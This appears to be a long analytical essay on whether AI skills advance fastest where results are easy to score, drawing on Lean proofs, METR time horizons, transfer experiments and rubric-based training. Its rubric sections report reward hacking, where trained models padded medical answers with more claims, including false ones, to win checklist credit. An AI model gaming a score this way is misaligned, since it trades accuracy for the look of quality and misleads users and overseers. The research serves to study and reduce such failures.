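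The code was 17 million lines long. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take a person more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

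In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it after five hours.

Lean thus settled the question within a day, whereas referees might have spent years on it, and nobody had to understand the argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 22 November nobody could yet explain the whole proof, and that Alpöge himself had not mastered large parts of it. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians value proofs largely for what they explain, which a proof checker does not measure.

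The certificate also doesn't show how Claude became able to find the proof. Lean accepts a valid proof whether it comes from a person, a trained model or a lucky guess. Anthropic may have trained Claude using rewards from Lean, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof, but the proof would look the same if Claude had learned mostly from textbooks and papers. A model can also run Lean while it works and fix whatever fails, which improves the proof without changing the model. The proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Lean can check them one at a time, so Claude could have received very frequent feedback during the project even if it had never trained on Lean.

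It is similarly unclear which training methods produced the FrontierMath results. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pre-training (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that one can definitely test. He may be right, but his prediction depends on how Anthropic trained Claude and what else that training would work on, and a correct proof is weak evidence about either.

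The human contribution is hard to separate too. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and led the work to a comparable situation for the real problem. He writes that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current AI could not have done it alone, pointing to months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician who is also an expert in AI. Both accounts are consistent with the same events, and only an attempt without Alpöge could show how much he mattered.

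Epoch AI has run a test of that kind on other problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and that outsiders rarely learn the cost, the amount of human help or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, gave five AI systems $300 for each problem and no human help, and accepted only solutions that passed in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

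GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems, although both sets are marked automatically. The Erdős problems are much harder, because Bloom picked them, partly for their difficulty, from 652 that mathematicians had left open. Checking doesn't explain the gap, since Lean is at least as reliable as Tier 4's answer key. A larger budget or a mathematician's guidance might change the result. At the success rate Bloom and Adamczewski measured, most of the 68 problems would be poor training material, since nearly every group of attempts would be all wrong.

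## Whether AI's abilities follow the ease of scoring

To test whether AI overtakes people first where results are easy to score, researchers have to compare its skill across many kinds of work. Percentage scores are little help, because 60% on one test may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The model is usually much faster than the person, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for an hour.

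### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, science, computer use and driving.

The method assumes that a model's success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

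*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where β measures how strongly length affects difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own software tasks β averaged about 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. For multiple-choice questions, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

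Where public results showed how models did on easier and harder tasks, METR estimated *h* and β together. Where there was only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for the *h* that would produce it. Many of the human times were rough. For a set of competitive programming problems, one METR researcher used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long such exercises had taken during practice for job interviews.

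Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a few minutes at most. They were growing about as fast, and METR estimated that they were about two years behind.

Driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR used reports from Tesla owners with self-driving software and counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate and average 100 minutes apart, the car has an even chance of driving for 100 × ln 2, or about 69, minutes without a takeover. The owners may have used the software mostly on roads where they trusted it, and METR thinks Waymo, another self-driving company, was probably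 far ahead of Tesla.

The gap in computer use may be smaller than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A model with a two-minute horizon needs 5.6 doublings to reach 100 minutes, and 3.9 of them fall between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian studied software tasks, so computer use may not follow the same curve.

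### Software since 2025

METR has newer figures for software. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The larger set was soon too easy for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the set. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

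In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be about 24 times the horizon of early 2025. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have been paid to spend weeks on a test task.

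The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

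The recent speed-up in the growth of AI's time horizon is some evidence that training on scores matters. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. The essay predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of computing spending, which implies that the rapid expansion of such training caused much of the speed-up. The timing fits this explanation, but developers also made other changes in those years.

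In January 2026, METR published a note on the original study's limits by one of its main researchers. A 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean that people can hand over every task of that length, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of hours in software, but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

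### What the benchmarks leave out

Wei noted that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular. METR adds that tasks that are easy to score are the easiest to improve on through reinforcement learning, and that people may choose benchmark topics where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but the nine benchmarks cover almost none of their main skills.

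This selection makes METR's comparison a poor test of whether AI's abilities follow the ease of scoring. If they do, progress should be slow where results are hard to score, but the nine benchmarks include little work of that kind. Most of their tasks are easy to score, so the large differences between the benchmarks must come mainly from something other than ease of scoring.

A benchmark can also overstate how well AI does in the field it tests. Anything a computer can mark can become training material, so an evaluator who wants a realistic result has to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies have already trained on. METR wrote in its January note that this is hard.

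Evidence about hard-to-score work therefore has to come from human judges. METR's November update included a few such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to judge, and in another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the tests useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. The designs are improving, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and with so few of them it is difficult to estimate a trend.

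Programming allows a closer comparison, because both computers and people can judge it. The SWE-bench benchmark consists of real software repairs that can be graded with a program's existing tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed these tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rejection rate for human programmers.

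Results from paid work inside AI companies differ even more from the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam then extrapolated METR's chart to models of the same strength and got horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

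Part of this ratio comes from how METR measures time. It times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would finish sooner, so a three-hour task on METR's scale might count as a one-hour task inside OpenAI. But the difference would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33 on its own.

Uneven ability could account for some of the rest. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) models a job as a series of tasks whose success rates multiply. Suppose a job has ten tasks. A person who does each one correctly 90% of the time completes the whole job 35% of the time. An AI that does nine of them correctly 99% of the time but the tenth only 20% of the time completes the job 18% of the time. If the person takes over the tenth task, they complete the job together 82% of the time. AI can therefore overtake people at most of the tasks in a job long before it can do the job alone.

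### An index of every occupation

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink avoid the selection problem by rating work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Their ratings of 17,951 American work tasks, described in the previous section, make up the RL Feasibility Index. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, get a zero, and every other task gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
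|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulation | Software can imitate the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Information | Everything relevant is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variety | Each instance is much like the last | 4.4 |
| Depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tools | The AI can work through text or code | 6.6 |
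| Product | The work leaves something that a judge can grade | 6.6 |

If *S* is the average of a task's eight scores, its place on the index is

(*S* − 1) / 9 × 100

so a task with eight ones gets 0 and a task with eight tens gets 100. The tasks that don't need a body average 52. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

All eight dimensions count equally, which doesn't fit well with the claim that ease of scoring is what matters. A task whose result nobody can verify, but that is perfect on the other seven dimensions, would get 87.5 out of 100. Such cases are probably rare, because tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be easy to simulate and to give frequent feedback. But that overlap also makes it hard to tell which of these properties would be responsible if AI turned out to be good at the high-scoring tasks.

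Data entry scores highest on the index, at 76, just ahead of proofreading and payroll. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56 and construction 8. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. By seniority, the average is 37.0 for entry-level workers, 42.9 for mid-level workers and 34.2 for executives. However, everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so a trainee accountant scores the same as the head of the department. The seniority averages therefore show that executives tend to work in lower-scoring occupations, but provide little evidence of how AI might move up through the ranks of a single profession.

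Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with one that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The older index rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality, with half credit if this would require extra software. The correlation between the two indexes is 0.912 across all occupations, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but it falls to 0.379 when physical tasks are removed. With the same change, the correlation with a version of the older index produced by human raters falls from 0.854 to −0.102.

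Much of the agreement thus came from physical work, which scored low on both indices. For work at a computer, the tasks on which a language model saves time are not generally those it would be easy to train on. Writers, editors and physicists rank high for time saved but low for trainability, because their results are hard to verify or their work is hard to simulate. Among all occupations, power plant operators and railway conductors rank low for time saved but high for trainability. They work with little text, but they can quickly see from instruments whether a decision was right.

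Some placements look odd. Mental health counsellors score a few points above the median occupation, although Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give psychotherapy as an example of work whose outcomes professionals dispute. Physical work lowers the median so much that an occupation can exceed it without being very suitable for training.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared these AI-assigned scores with the automation that has happened. The index measures how trainable a task appears to be, and a task can be trainable without any company having trained an AI to do it. The low score for chief executives is a prediction that AI will be slow to learn the job, so it can't be evidence that the prediction is right.

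### Driving, computer use and persuasion

Driving counts against the simple claim that AI gains skill wherever results are easy to measure. A car can automatically record whether its driver took over, but AI has no easy way to practise driving, for the safety reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor gave. This is consistent with the longer list of conditions, which includes attempts that are easy to make and repeat.

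Visual computer use is a better counterexample, at least for 2025. A developer can restart a computer in the same state as often as she likes, and a program can often check whether the right file or setting has changed. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks METR used, examined 550 failures and found misplaced mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them. The models had often planned the right steps but missed the button. Misplaced clicks can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, which can give them a web page's underlying code instead of a picture.

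AI's progress has also varied among games that are equally easy to score. A program can score a hand of poker as quickly as a game of chess, yet computers took at least twenty years longer to beat the best people at poker.

Persuasion looks hard to score, yet AI acquired it early. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that usable scores exist outside mathematics and code.

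But persuasion is easier to score than it looks. Researchers can measure how much people donate soon after a conversation with an AI, or ask for their opinions before and after it. It is hard to score whether people were right to change their minds. Developers may not have used such scores in training, though, and the AI may have learned to persuade mostly from what people have written.

### Rival explanations

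An abundance of text would explain persuasion well, and computer use too, since people write far more about what they did on a computer than about exactly where they clicked. It would also explain why models are good at programming, which has an enormous written record. It can't explain AlphaZero, which was trained without text, and it doesn't easily explain the result on METR's philosophy task. Philosophers have been writing arguments and criticising one another's for more than two thousand years, yet the models were worse than people at scoring them.

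Poor perception and the lack of a body explain other weaknesses. Dishwashing is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a plate is clean, but a language model has no hands. In its January note, METR attributes some of the delay in computer use to poor perception. These explanations are convincing where they apply, but they don't explain why AI should be better at proving a theorem than at choosing a research question, because both can be done at a keyboard.

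According to Coey, the standard explanation is the broader one that people and AI run on different hardware and learn differently, and that evolution made people good at whatever helped their ancestors. Coey doubts that this is sufficient, because AI has made steady progress at recognising faces, producing language and understanding other people, all of which presumably helped those ancestors too.

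The effect of commercial priority is harder to separate from the effect of easy scoring. AI companies employ many programmers, sell tools to many more and hope to automate their own research, so they would have worked hard on code even if it were difficult to check. They would also like to sell AI that can manage a department or win a large contract, but they have made less progress on that. However, a company may make code a priority partly because it is easy to score, in which case the two explanations overlap.

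Missing context, rather than the difficulty of scoring, could explain why AI does worse on work that is hard to score. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a person and an AI can both start with no background. Most work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of who wants what. A task that comes with all its instructions is easier to attempt and usually easier to mark, so an AI that lacked only background would do well on benchmarks and badly in an office.

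Comparisons within programming are the most useful for choosing between these explanations, because the written record, the absence of physical work and the commercial interest are much the same whether a computer or a person judges the code. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Only the judging changes, so missing context can't fully explain the drop either, although it may explain why the agents overlooked things an experienced colleague would have noticed.

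This is the pattern one would expect if AI had become best at the part of programming that tests measure. But a person who reads the whole program can object to things that tests don't check, and would object to some of them in human work too. To show that AI is further behind people on what tests miss, METR would need the same judges to mark human programmers' solutions to the same tasks, without knowing which solutions were AI's.

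## Whether skill spreads to work that is hard to score

If AI gets good at hard-to-score work soon after it masters easy-to-score work, the order in step 4 hardly matters, because a head start of a year or two would probably end before most institutions had handed any decisions to AI. Skill could spread in two ways. Training on scored tasks might also improve performance on unscored ones, which researchers call transfer. Or developers might create scores for work that has none, usually by having another AI mark it.

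### From mathematics to conversation

Transfer is hard to study in commercial models because AI companies train them on many kinds of task at once. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Every copy got 5,000 prompts (questions or requests) and the same learning procedure. Some copies practised on competition mathematics, some on questions from many academic fields and some on open-ended chat requests. The score came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, an AI trained on people's choices to predict which responses they prefer. The reward model never saw the known answers.

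| Prompts and score | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
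| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two columns of figures give the percentage of problems solved, and the last two give roughly the percentage of replies that an AI judge preferred to another model's.

Mathematics and code skills improved by similar amounts whichever kind of task was used for training. The copy trained only on chat requests did almost as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics. The model probably had much of this ability already, since training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to raise its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. Yin and colleagues add that a good reward model may itself have learned something about correctness.

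Conversation improved much more unevenly. Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the gain that chat training produced on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard, so a good deal of skill spread from scored work to open-ended work. But more training with a verifier did not seem to spread it further. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. With a reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising as the number of chat prompts grew, from 34.8 at 1,000 to 61.2 at 5,000, although the larger sets also meant more training steps.

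A model twice the size showed the same pattern, and a second AI judge gave lower scores but still put the chat-trained copy well ahead. But reward models and AI judges may both give high scores to qualities that people don't value, so some of the chat-trained copy's advantage may come from having learned to produce those qualities. The tests also covered only single replies. A judge can compare two replies in seconds, which makes conversation much easier to score than running a hospital.

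Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit in a larger model. After training on reasoning tasks alone, it scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard. Adding general requests raised this to 84.8, with almost no change in mathematics. But when they trained on general requests alone, the answers soon grew longer without better reasoning, and they stopped training after about 150 rounds. Yin and colleagues did not have this problem when they trained on chat prompts alone. The two groups used different reward models and length limits, and either could explain the difference.

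### How far transfer reaches

Other experiments have found transfer between tasks that look different. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that, after learning to predict text, practised only on logic puzzles. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), practising simple video games such as Snake improved a model's mathematics, whereas learning to imitate the same game data made its mathematics worse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports that skill transfers better from reinforcement learning than from imitation, which suggests that models learn something more general from scores than from worked examples.

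Most of this transfer is to mathematics, though, which seems to improve with training in almost any field. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a gain of about 20 percentage points on MATH500 whichever of four fields a model practised in, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with practice on logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields helped with mathematics, code and science, but that improving at logic, simulation and work with tables mostly required training in the same field. Logic puzzles are as easy to mark as mathematics, so ease of scoring can't explain the difference. Both papers suggest that it comes from what the models had already learned from text. If so, skill should spread to law, which has an enormous written record, sooner than to work that people rarely write down.

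Training in some settings can also make a model worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) is about agents in settings such as an online shop and a box-pushing puzzle. In preliminary experiments, their scores rose in the settings they practised in and fell in settings they had not seen. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but improved them only a little.

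Some of the disagreement may come from differences in models and tests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) argues that the findings can be reconciled, but still calls the extent of transfer "actively debated". Like most benchmarks, these studies mainly cover work that is easy to score, so they provide little evidence on whether skill spreads to work that is hard to score.

### Turning a checklist into a score

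When a question has no known answer, developers can use a rubric reward, a training score based on a written list of criteria. A person or an AI writes the list for each question, including both merits and faults, and gives each criterion a weight. An AI judge then decides which criteria apply to the answer. A program adds up the weights of the merits that are present and the faults that are absent, then divides by the total weight of all the criteria.

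Suppose a patient who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests another way to treat the pain | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to stop his blood pressure medicine | −4 | No | Yes |

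Answer A scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 0.79. Answer B scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 14, or 0.71, so training favours A. But if the author had given the dangerous advice a weight of −2, A would score 9/12, or 0.75, and B would score 10/12, or 0.83, so training would favour B. An answer that recommended ten times the safe dose would lose no points under either set of weights, because no item on the list covers the dose.

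Training can then proceed as it does with a verifiable reward. The reliability of the score depends on the judge and the list.

### Better marks for worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge and the checklist separately. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak AI judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same checklists.

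The weak judge made more mistakes as training went on. Among the medical criteria it newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only hinted at a claim.

To test the list, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

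The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these checklists went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to getting facts right or leaving things out. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The model therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

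The judges without checklists were also AIs, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts only on single criteria, so doctors might not share its overall preference for the original model. But the drop in accuracy would be hard to defend in medicine, however complete the answers were. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge and likewise found that the judge's scores rose while answer quality stalled or fell.

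### Repairing the checklist

A better judge removes part of the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Another approach is to change the list of criteria at each training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out some of the criteria each time, usually about 30% or 50%. They scored all answers to the same question against the same shortened list, so the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as starting every answer with a neat summary to look well organised, then earns a reward only some of the time.

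A stronger judge not used in training measured the effect of dropout. On science questions, the largest model's score without dropout peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points. With dropout, which left out about half the criteria, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over the last third of training, dropout raised scores by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A developer who ended the ordinary science run at its peak would have had a better model than one who used dropout to the end. But she would have needed the stronger judge to find the peak, and it cost 20 times as much as the one used for training.

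Checklists often contain the same requirement twice. If a program drops each criterion at random half the time, it drops both copies only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further in both fields.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the criteria one at a time. A model learning to write short stories practised on one criterion for 100 steps, then a second was added, and so on, with the newest always carrying half the weight. Each stage lasted only 100 steps because with longer practice on one criterion, such as plot coherence, the model kept improving on that criterion but its stories got worse overall. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, which compared stories in pairs instead of giving them marks.

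This method depends on a model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one, and Wentworth disputes the general claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Motwani and colleagues tested the method by having a model write several stories and pick the best. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. Wentworth's objection is strongest where flaws are hard to see even when someone looks for them, and a short story probably has fewer such flaws than a large program.

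Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training on a fixed checklist stopped helping within a few hundred steps, while the curriculum was still helping after 1,000. The curriculum also raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed checklist.

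Motwani and colleagues also tried a form of dropout. It raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 57.5% to 65.7% on one writing test but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. With the curriculum, the win rates on these tests were 73.9% and 69.3%.

The annotators' verdict is good evidence that developers can train AI on some work that has no known answer. But people can read two short stories in minutes and say which they prefer. Motwani and colleagues have not yet tried the method on research or long-term planning. They propose to judge the output of each stage of that work, but a research plan may look excellent at every stage and still fail.

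### When data from one task helps another

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, ask how far automation would spread through a whole economy if AI learned from data about the work people do. In their economic model, firms give each task to people or to AI, whichever is cheaper. AI's productivity at task *i* is

*fᵢ* × *Aᵢ*^η

where *Aᵢ* is the amount of useful data, *fᵢ* is how much AI gains from data on that task, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly extra data lose their value. If η is 0.2, twice as much data makes AI about 15% more productive. Performing a task also generates more data about it. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that tasks that are easier to verify may generate useful data faster, which in the model is equivalent to a higher *fᵢ*.

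They first assume that data on one task are useless for every other. The outcome then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. If σ is at most 1/η (5 when η is 0.2), AI eventually takes over practically every task. This happens either because the lagging tasks are too hard to replace, or because extra data on the leading tasks lose value too quickly for their advantage to keep growing.

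If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how much AI gains from data, automation remains partial. Firms shift production to the tasks AI does best, which generates more data on those tasks, and people continue to do the rest.

In this model, even modest transfer between tasks would make the gap temporary. If data on each task help with every other task, directly or through a chain of other tasks, and the links are not vanishingly weak, AI eventually takes over practically every task, whatever the values of σ and η.

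But the gap could still last a very long time. With a fixed amount of capital, no transfer and σ below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

*t*^(−η/(1−η))

where *t* is time. If η is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, and halving the share takes 16 times as long as has already passed. If people still did 10% of tasks after ten years, they would do 5% after about 160 years. If η were 0.5, they would reach 5% after about 20. Farboodi and colleagues use 0.2 in their simulations to illustrate the model, not as a measured value. In those simulations, transfer gave automation a boost without changing its long-run pace.

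Uneven transfer of skill could further delay the automation of some tasks. Farboodi and colleagues describe an economy with a core, such as software, where skill at one task carries over strongly to other core tasks but very little to the rest of the economy. AI automates the core quickly. More transfer within the core can delay automation elsewhere, because it makes scarce computers more useful in the core.

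In a version of the model where the economy can build more computers and robots, automation finishes in a finite time and growth becomes explosive. But all tasks are alike in this model, so it doesn't show how long hard-to-score tasks would lag behind.

In the model, more data also always make AI more productive, at every task and without limit. That assumption seems doubtful where nobody can tell good work from bad, as in diplomacy. An AI trained on a century of diplomatic records might only learn to act like a typical diplomat, so its productivity could level off near or below the human level. Farboodi and colleagues treat how strongly skill transfers between tasks as an open empirical question. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who sees some signs that better coding improves general reasoning but wants a lot more evidence.

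### Evidence for a temporary or a lasting gap

Someone who thinks the gap is temporary would have to show that AI is catching up with people on long, open-ended work that is hard to score. The best test of transfer would be an experiment like Yin and colleagues', but with weeks-long projects instead of single replies. One model would train only on tasks with a verifier, and experts would compare its projects with human professionals' without knowing which were which. To show that new scores work, one would have to find that experts who had not seen the checklist preferred the trained model's work, and kept preferring it as training continued. METR's finding that AI-designed tests went from clearly below its standard to borderline within a year is a small piece of evidence of this kind.

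Evidence that the gap is lasting would have to show that it persists despite serious attempts to close it. The plateau that Yin and colleagues found with verifiers would have to appear in much larger models too, and with a greater variety of scored tasks. Rubric training would have to keep making answers worse even with excellent judges and carefully balanced lists, but so far each improvement in the judge or the list has reduced the damage. The evidence would also have to rule out neglect by AI companies as the cause.

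Both would need to measure the gap in years, by comparing when AI reaches the same standard, relative to skilled people, in different kinds of work. A gap that stays at two years while AI improves is temporary for any particular task, because AI reaches the standard two years later. If the gap grows with each new standard, it could last for decades even though AI never stops improving at work that is hard to score.

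## When the score departs from the goal

Police departments in the United States use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' promotions and pay. A fall in recorded burglaries therefore helps an officer's career even if the number of burglaries hasn't changed. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) reports that CompStat made cities much safer at first, but that officers also learned to under-report crime. At one point reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers who were interviewed put the real fall at about 40%.

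AI training has the same weakness because it strengthens whatever raised the score. For example, models learned to pad their medical answers to satisfy a checklist. Raising a proxy earns the rewards people have attached to it. How much this serves the goal depends on how the proxy is related to the goal and how hard someone tries to raise the proxy.

### Four ways a measure fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Strathern's better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Manheim, 2018, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law.

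In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players. If goal and error follow independent bell curves of equal width, error accounts on average for half of a top scorer's lead over the mean. This happens with any inexact measure, though the highest scorer is still the best guess.

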